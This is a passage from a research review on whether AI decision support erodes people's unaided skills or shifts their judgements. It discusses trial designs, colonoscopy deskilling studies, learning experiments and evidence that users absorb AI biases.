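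The extra information makes the global effect harder to measure. If all eight groups are the same size, three quarters of the participants contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 2, but only a quarter do in period 4. In a simple trial that gave half the participants the tool throughout, everyone would contribute in every period. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that limit the worst-case error across the four effects. For 100 radiologists and four periods, their formula puts about 18 in the never-assisted group, 15 in the always-assisted group, 13 in each group that starts late and 9 in each group that stops early.

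The design assumes that nine radiologists make one decision each in each period, which is too few decisions to detect a loss of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%, a trial needs roughly 1,250 unaided decisions in each of the two groups. Twenty-five radiologists per group could make that many by reading 50 scans each, but the trial would need more radiologists if they differed much in skill. A hospital could also make each period a month long, although the "immediate" effect would then include a month of getting used to the tool.

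Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered afterwards. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the searching and screening, and one researcher corrected the extracted data. In half of the trials with known figures, each person made 28 decisions or fewer, which a busy radiologist might make in a morning.

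### Why randomising case by case misleads

Fifty-two of the 274 trials randomised individual decisions, so that the same person had the tool for some cases and not for others. This design needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. But it works only if having the tool in one case does not affect how a person decides the next.

Suppose a doctor sees the tool's advice in a random half of her cases. In her assisted cases, she has only half the exposure she would have if the hospital used the tool for everyone. If use gradually changes how she responds to advice, the trial captures only part of the change. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for three kinds of change. In a long trial, all three of their formulas reduce to

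error in the estimated global effect = −(1 − *p*) × habituation effect,

where *p* is the share of cases with assistance. The table applies this to a tool that is right 75% of the time and assists in half of the cases. The assumed changes in behaviour are invented.

| What develops with use | Change in how often the doctor agrees with the tool after full exposure | Habituation effect | Error in the trial's estimate |
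|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 20 points more, whether the advice is right or wrong | +10 points | −5 points |
| Alert fatigue | 5 points less, whether the advice is right or wrong | −2.5 points | +1.25 points |
| Calibration | 20 points more when the advice is right, 20 points less when it is wrong | +20 points | −10 points |

Automation bias improves accuracy here because the model assumes that a doctor's extra agreement falls equally on right and wrong advice. Under that assumption, agreeing more with a tool that is usually right always helps. The same bias could make a good doctor less accurate, because she disagrees with a tool mostly when it is wrong. The error would then change sign too, but the trial would still miss half of the effect.

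These three models also assume that unaided skill stays the same. If it falls, accuracy in the trial's comparison cases falls too. Suppose that, in the earlier example, habituation and skill loss both grow in proportion to exposure. A doctor who has the tool in half of her cases would then be right in 83.5% of assisted cases and 72.5% of unassisted ones. The trial would show a benefit of 11 points, although giving everyone the tool would raise accuracy by only 7 points.

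A hospital that hides the advice in a random tenth of cases has the same problem. It would find a benefit of almost 12 points. That figure correctly measures how much the tool helps its current users, but it counts the skill they have lost as a benefit of the tool, so the tool appears more useful as they lose more skill.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, described a related problem in bail decisions. A judge who wants to be consistent may largely ignore a risk score that she sees in only half of her cases, even if she would use a score that she always saw. Randomising by case would then underestimate the effect of giving scores in every case. It could also overestimate the effect, for instance if a judge starts to ignore high-risk warnings once she sees more than she can respond to. Raji and Liu propose randomising judges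 as well as cases, so that some judges always see the scores and others never do.

In the Dane County bail experiment, risk scores made little difference to a single judge's decisions. The researchers tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it. But their test only reshuffled the order of the cases and kept the share with scores at half, so Raji and Liu argue that it could not detect an effect of the share itself. This weakens the experiment's evidence, because it is unknown whether the judge would have used the scores more if they had come with every case.

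The double wedge design removes this bias, but its estimates vary more from trial to trial. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising cases only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past exposure mattered a lot, and about 3,700 when it mattered little. The median trial in their review had 89. A small trial may therefore estimate the global effect more accurately by randomising cases, but that design cannot separate the other three effects without strong assumptions about how people change.

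### Several traits and a moving comparison

The skilling effect describes one outcome at one moment. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose a broader framework based on "residual human states", meaning what a person carries forward after using AI. This can include competence, reliance, biases, motivation, awareness of one's own mistakes, and agency. For each trait,

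residual effect at time *τ* = trait at *τ* after using the AI − trait at *τ* after the alternative,

where *τ* is the time since use ended. The alternative could be working without AI or using a different version of the tool.

The traits can change in different directions. In one experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, medical students who had trained with a flawed AI system later repeated its error when working without it, but did slightly better than untreated students on other cases. A single accuracy score can hide such a pattern or make one change look like another. In a second experiment, students who had received feedback did better on unaided cases in which the right answer was always "positive". They may have learned to recognise the condition or become more inclined to answer "positive". Their lower accuracy on the other cases fits the second explanation, so a test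 of unaided skill needs both positive and negative cases.

The comparison group's skill can also change over time. In the radiology example, if all the radiologists started at 75%, the long-term users lost 5 points. If they all started at 70%, the long-term users lost nothing, but the others gained 5 points from practice that the tool had replaced for the long-term users. The skilling effect is −5 either way, and only a test given before the tool arrives, with cases as difficult as those in the later test, can distinguish these cases. Both count as deskilling in the sense used here, but a trainee who never learned a skill needs teaching, while an experienced radiologist may need only practice.

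The comparison group's activity also matters. Trattner imagines that people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with an AI fact-checker, 70% after practising without one, and 60% after an unrelated activity. Practising with the AI taught them something, but no more than practising without it would have. In most workplaces, people without the tool still do the job, so the fair comparison is with practice without it.

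Effects can also fade or grow after use ends, and part of the change may come from the comparison group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show this by reanalysing an experiment with 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some talked to an AI system that argued against the misconception, and others had a neutral AI conversation. Immediately afterwards, belief was 36.6 points lower on a 100-point scale in the corrected group than in the neutral group. Two months later, the gap was 20.8 points. Of the 15.8-point decrease, 6.0 points came from belief rising in the corrected group and 9.8 from belief falling in the neutral group, which had received no correction. Part of that fall may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme when measured again.

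The experiment concerned beliefs, not decision support, and lasted only two months. The framework is mainly a way to organise measurements. Nobody has measured the full set of traits in one group of people, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues chose their four cases to illustrate the framework, not to test it. Its practical value is in getting researchers to measure several outcomes, on several dates, in both groups, and to report each group's change as well as the gap between the groups.

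### Dropout and exclusions

People who have come to depend on a tool may refuse to work without it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had this problem when it paid software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The double wedge design requires assigning each participant to work entirely with or entirely without AI. METR notes that this kind of assignment would stop developers from holding back tasks but make more of them refuse to join.

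Such refusals would probably hide a loss of skill. Suppose that without the tool, 80 of 100 long-term users are still right 75% of the time and the other 20 are right only 50% of the time, so the average is 70%, as in the example. If half of the weaker 20 refuse the unaided test, the average among the rest is 72.2%, and the skilling effect appears to be −2.8 points instead of −5.

Excluding participants can make AI use look more harmful than it is. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the comparison group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the later unaided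 test, the AI group scored 17 points lower. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened everyone before the AI was available, the gap was 6 points. Researchers can avoid this bias by excluding people only for what they did before one group received the AI.

The comparison group may also use AI without permission, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists as a threat to such trials. This unauthorized use usually makes the groups more alike, hiding both benefits and harms. With more than a billion people using AI, even a group that has never used a particular tool may have lost some of the same skills by using another.

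### Updates during a trial

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial. *Principles and Guidelines* accordingly recommends fixing the model version. This makes the results easier to interpret, but after a two-year trial they may describe a product that is no longer in use. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls this the problem of the moving intervention and points out that not every update creates a new intervention. If a tutoring program gets a new language model but still gives the same kind of feedback, older evidence about learning may still apply. Another option, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) attributes to Rosenthal and colleagues, is to allow updates within the trial and monitor their effects continuously.

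If every group receives an update on the same day, comparisons on any one date remain fair, but the estimate of the habituation effect would compare people used to the old version with people who have seen only the new one. The skilling effect is less affected because nobody has the tool during the test, although the estimate then reflects the combined effect of several versions. Language models add another difficulty because their answers depend on how each user writes prompts and may adapt to that user. Wang and Baiocchi leave language models for future work.

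### Is it ethical to withhold a useful tool?

Doctors usually accept a randomised trial only if it is uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* argues that equipoise is harder to apply to newer designs, such as trials that change as results come in. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) consulted a panel of 14 experts about a trial of AI that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Most of those who answered the question about equipoise thought it was not very different for AI than for other medical interventions.

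Researchers may be unsure whether a tool will weaken doctors' skills over five years but quite sure that it helps patients today, which makes it hard to justify taking the tool away to measure a loss of skill. In the radiology example, taking it away from long-term users would lead to about 120 more wrong readings per 1,000 patients.

A hospital can test radiologists' unaided skill on archived scans with known diagnoses, where mistakes harm nobody. It can also introduce the tool to groups of radiologists in random order over a year or two. Many hospitals would stagger the introduction anyway because they cannot train everyone at once. At each stage, radiologists who have the tool and those still waiting would read the same archived scans without it, and the difference in their accuracy would estimate how use of the tool has changed unaided skill. People may concentrate harder in a test than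 on an ordinary shift, so the test could miss a loss of vigilance. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the tool, so measuring the effect of five years of use would require keeping some radiologists waiting for five years.

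## Does unaided skill decline after long use?

People who have worked with decision support may do worse without it for three reasons. They may have lost the skill, they may never have learned it because the system did the work, or they may still have it but try less hard or doubt their own judgement. The best evidence about lost skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, because clinics routinely record what experienced doctors find with and without AI. Experiments with programmers, school pupils and online participants provide evidence on the other two reasons, but most lasted about an hour or less.

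### A fall in detection in Poland

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer. AI tools help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

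Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool for a trial that used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

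No clinic in the study went without the tool, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These examinations replaced screening, so the doctors were not necessarily busier. But the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. For more than a third of patients, the records did not show why they had the examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science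 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Yet in an analysis of 20 randomised trials, such tools raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The data from Budzyń and colleagues cannot show which of two explanations is right. One is that the doctors had become so much less careful that the tool could not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this view, and suggest that a similar decline in unaided performance may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. The other is that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower detection rates both with and without AI even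 if there were no deskilling.

The decline also varied widely between clinics. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the clinic with the lowest. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique, interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a clinic that had an unusually good autumn would tend to fall back towards its normal rate. This could explain which clinics fell most, but not why the average fell.

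Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall rate after AI was introduced would have been about 26.4%, so they account for roughly two thirds of the decline. Because so much of the decline comes from five people, a local change, such as a different mix of patients at one clinic, could have caused much of it.

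If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have searched less carefully. They had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like after a few months of part-time use. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and motivated without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. The missed growths were probably small, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. However, these numbers are too low to rule out a change.

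Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, describe the change as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and can attend to other things, such as making sure that they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure where doctors directed their attention, and detection with AI was no higher than before. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

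### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had previously done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall, including adenomas) of 5 mm or larger. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.

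| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the doctors lost the tool, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before AI, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor a lasting benefit.

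How strongly this counts against deskilling depends on how large a decline the study could have detected. If detection had fallen by 6 percentage points, as it did in Poland, a study this size would have had roughly a 90% chance of finding a significant difference among the experienced doctors, but only about a 60% chance among the less experienced ones. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed just 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Results for individual doctors are weak evidence because, with 100 examinations per phase, chance alone can easily move a doctor's rate by 10 percentage points.

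The median age of the less experienced doctors' patients also rose, from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in patients with this disease, so both changes should have raised the detection rate. The comparison between the first and last phases accounted for differences between doctors but not for these differences between patients. The doctors' unaided skill could therefore have declined slightly even if their detection rate stayed steady.

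The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice between the two phases, which might have improved their detection without AI. If so, an unchanged rate could mean that the tool slowed their learning. Or they may have had little left to learn, since an earlier study found that trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 examinations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group that never used AI.

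### A three-year study in Japan

A third team, Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre in Japan for three years after it introduced AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, they analysed more than 4,700 examinations, matching patients examined with and without the tool. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, including in examinations without AI, while those who started lower stayed about the same.

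The editorial calls this the first robust evidence that long use of such a tool does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong for a study at one centre with no comparison group of doctors working without AI. Three years of ordinary practice could have improved detection among the better doctors, or offset a loss caused by the tool. The editorial acknowledges that the study team included developers of the tool. It also wrongly suggests that the decline in the Polish study occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, since all 19 doctors in that study were very experienced.

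A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, with invasive cancers found at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. However, the study did not assign the tool at random, so doctors may have examined more of the patients with suspected cancer without it. The letter is about performance with AI, not lost skill, but it shows a weakness in the detection rate. A doctor who finds one tiny adenoma scores the same as one who finds a large adenoma, so a steady rate does not guarantee that doctors are finding the growths that matter most.

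### Do the colonoscopy studies contradict each other?

The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than their headlines suggest. Both teams report an odds ratio, which here is the odds of finding a growth after AI was introduced divided by the odds before. For experienced doctors in Norway it was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Given a starting detection rate of 28.3%, that interval covers anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, and the difference between the two estimates is small enough to be chance. A decline of 3 or 4 points would fit both studies.

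If the difference is real, the timing of the tests may explain it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is gone. A temporary decline would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of knowledge. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI on other occasions, and their unaided detection did not fall.

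The choice of measure could also matter. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a Norwegian measure that ignores polyps under 5 mm would not show the same change. That measure also depends on the doctor's own estimate of polyp size, while the Polish team relied on laboratory results.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the tool while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it, and mention that doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool have little reason to change how they work, so this group may not have been a real test of how reliance affects skill.

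In a review of the wider medical literature, Sánchez similarly classes the evidence that AI erodes unaided skill as a signal from single or weakly designed studies. Such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Researchers can study whether AI prevents people from acquiring a skill more easily than whether it weakens an existing one, because they can choose a skill that no participant has. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

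Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for programmers who had used AI and 67% for those who had not. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With so few participants, the true gap could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not.

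The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check AI-written code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether they had access to it. Four participants who used it to write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave participants little reason to study code that already worked.

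Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported a larger experiment in schools in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Pupils practised mathematics with an open chatbot, with a chatbot designed as a tutor, or without AI, and then took an exam alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026. Both chatbots raised practice scores, but neither raised exam scores.

| Compared with pupils without AI | Practice score | Exam score | 95% confidence interval for the exam |
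|---|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | +13.7 points | −5.4 points | −12.4 to +1.5 |
| Tutor | +36.1 points | −0.4 points | −4.2 to +3.3 |

The original analysis had found the 5.4-point exam loss statistically significant. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced the estimate exactly but calculated its uncertainty differently. The experiment assigned whole classes to each version, and pupils in the same class share a teacher and many other conditions. The 2,848 observations came from only 44 classes, so they contain far less information than 2,848 independent observations would. In six of the 13 classes with the open chatbot, the teacher had no class in another group, so those classes could not help separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. When they corrected for the small number of classes, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance rose from 2% to about 11%. When they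 did not adjust for teachers, the estimated loss shrank to 2 points.

The open chatbot may still have been harmful, since most of the effects consistent with the reanalysis are negative. The result for the tutor is more certain and perhaps more useful. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 points, but the data rule out an exam gain of more than about 3 points. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated what pupils could do alone.

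*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people spent about an hour solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle required putting six objects in the right order. During the middle 20 minutes, some people could pay a small part of their earnings to have an AI reveal an object's position. Everyone worked without the AI before and after.

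All groups improved. The number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical test. By the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. If the AI had any effect here, it slowed learning rather than eroding a skill people already had. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. People chose how long to think, so this may partly reflect motivation.

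### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu and colleagues measured this by letting people skip problems. In their experiments, participants first worked with or without a chatbot that had the answers and then worked on three problems alone. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
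|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, repeated with fairer screening | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the reading experiment but not in the fractions experiment. Skipping accounts for at most about half of the 13-point gap in reading scores, because among the questions people attempted, those who had used AI solved about 83%, compared with about 90% for those who had not used it.

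In the fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the later problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The few people who had the AI but did not use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although both had practised alone. Those who ignored the AI must have been more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on a short test beforehand. Similar differences between people probably explain some of the gap between those who copied answers and those who asked for hints.

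Liu and colleagues suggest that people might give up because ordinary effort feels unusually slow after getting answers in seconds. People may also never discover what they can do alone, which resembles the loss of confidence that Buijsman and colleagues call metacognitive deskilling. Solve and skip rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that people were merely annoyed that the AI had disappeared without warning. The stakes were also low, because participants earned the same whether or not they tried. A doctor is much less likely to skip a patient, though she might spend less time searching a scan, as the Polish doctors may have done.

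### Four weeks with a fact-checking chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, held three sessions, two weeks apart, in which participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points.

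The main finding was that accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. But people judged these items at the end of a 40-minute session, straight after long conversations with the chatbot, so tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on it could have contributed to the fall. This order applied in the first session too, so the 15.3 points do not measure a change from before people had ever used the AI.

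The judgements at the start of each session give a cleaner test. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues therefore describe some recovery between sessions. They had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so even a clear decline could have come from boredom with the study. Of the 105 people who started, only 67 were in the final analysis.

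The later decline was almost entirely on fake items. People did no better on real items, so they had become worse at telling the two apart, at least by the end of a session, rather than just more inclined to call everything real. The study provides no evidence that a month of correct and well-argued answers taught people to judge the news for themselves.

### Evidence of improvement

AI can also leave people better at working alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues (2025) in which people wrote better without AI after practising with it. The stronger doctors in Japan improved in their unaided examinations, although this may have had other causes. At Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, clinicians with the AI tool came to trigger fewer of its alerts, but nobody tested them without it.

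These results are no stronger than the evidence of harm, but they show that help does not always weaken the skills of the person who receives it. A finished piece of writing can serve as an example to learn from, and a mark on the screen can show a doctor what she tends to overlook, but someone who pastes an answer without reading it learns nothing from it. The system's design may make learning more or less likely, and the tutor in the school experiment was meant to make it more likely.

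### Minutes, weeks and months

The studies that randomly assigned AI use are short, and the longer studies lack a comparison group. The table shows how long people had used AI and how soon afterwards they worked without it.

| Study | Time with AI | When people worked without it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | After a short break |
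| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | A practice session in class | Minutes afterwards |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over four weeks | Immediately afterwards, and again two weeks later |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to about three months, on some days | On other days in the same months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Several months | In the months after AI was removed |
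| Okumura and colleagues | Up to three years | In other examinations over the same years |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this gap is hard to close. Records of everyday AI use cover enormous numbers of people, but they show what people produce rather than whether those people are learning. Trials can measure learning, but only in far fewer people. A company could see its junior programmers finish more work every month and have no sign that they weren't learning to find errors.

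Some results suggest that people recover when they stop using AI. The decline in the misinformation study was smaller after a two-week break than at the end of a session, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss in the months after they stopped using the tool. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither study had a comparison group. Recovery after a break would also be of limited help to a hospital that uses AI every day, because when a tool fails in the middle of an examination, the doctor has to work with the attention and skill she has at that moment.

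## Do users take on a system's biases and values?

A doctor can find out whether she has lost a skill by working without the system for a while. It is harder for her to find out whether her values have changed, because she would judge the change by the values she has now. Buijsman and colleagues argue that long use of AI advice could change people's values in a way that makes them less authentic. Their argument has four premises:

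1. Advice changes people's judgements in ways that last after they stop using the system.
2. People do not notice these changes.
3. People can neither endorse nor reject a change that they cannot notice.
4. Such changes add up over time.

If all four are true, someone who uses a system for years could end up acting on values that are not her own. Researchers have tested persistence, awareness and accumulation separately, mostly in experiments on opinions and simple judgements. Whether an unnoticed change makes a person less autonomous is a philosophical question.

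### Do people repeat a system's errors without it?

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. In one version of the task, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but always wrongly labeled those with 40% dark cells as positive. Participants classified samples with this advice, then classified new ones without it.

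Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the experiment with 86 medical students. The table shows error rates on the type of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI's advice | Later, without advice | People who had not had advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
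| 2025, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |

The students also applied the bias to new samples. Some later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. Students who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others.

On the remaining samples, students who had used the AI made almost no errors, while the others made errors about 2% of the time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single change could explain both the bias and the lower error rate, so the lower error rate doesn't show that the AI also taught students a useful skill. Suppose a student starts to call samples positive at 40% dark cells instead of above 50%. She will get the 40% samples wrong, but she will also be less likely to miss a positive sample with 60% dark cells.

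Thresholds like this can reflect values. In real diagnosis, a doctor's threshold for calling a result positive depends partly on how many false alarms she would accept to avoid missing one case. If she picked up a system's threshold, she could start making that trade-off differently without having reconsidered it. The experiments do not show this happening, because participants had a fixed rule to follow and the AI led them to break it.

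These experiments are also weak evidence of lasting effects. Participants worked without the AI immediately after using it, and Vicente and Matute suggest that some may have needed time to go back to examining each sample carefully. The medical students received no feedback, but doctors sometimes learn the true diagnosis. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study "is not consistent with medical imaging".

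Changes in opinion can partly persist for weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. People who heard the favourable view rated social media 0.17 standard deviations higher afterwards, and 0.10 higher three weeks later. In the data that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, the correction of psychology misconceptions also partly lasted for two months.

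The closest evidence from professional work is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). A group of clinicians began to make decisions differently after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them.

### Do people notice the influence?

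In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The researchers gave the others an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, set to either favour or criticise social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction.

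The assistant's suggestions were slanted, but only 10% of people who already agreed with its position, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues also conclude that most people were unaware of the assistant's influence. Only 34% of those who agreed with its position, and about 20% of those who disagreed, said that it had inspired or changed their argument. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because the assistant may not have influenced most people. The survey results would look the same if only 10% of people had changed their answer, and more than 10% reported an influence.

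The researchers asked participants only after the task what they had thought before it. They assigned the assistants at random, so these earlier opinions should have been about the same in every group. But the assistants also affected the recalled opinions, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants therefore seem to have misremembered their earlier opinions, and people who do that cannot notice a change by comparing their old view with their new one.

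*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports newer experiments with 2,582 people, in which opinions again moved towards the assistant's position and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text, which suggests that people are more easily persuaded by arguments they have worked into their own writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce this influence.

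Other research also suggests that knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with an AI chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust the chatbot less. But the label did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

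Warnings worked better in the tissue task. Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments found that they made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias, although people with AI advice still made more errors than people without it. Perhaps warnings help more when people can check each answer against a rule, which they cannot do with an opinion. Even so, people can know that a source is unreliable without knowing how it has changed their judgement. In the 2023 experiments, 58% of the AI users in the second and 81% of participants in the third had noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many still repeated its error.

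### Do small influences add up?

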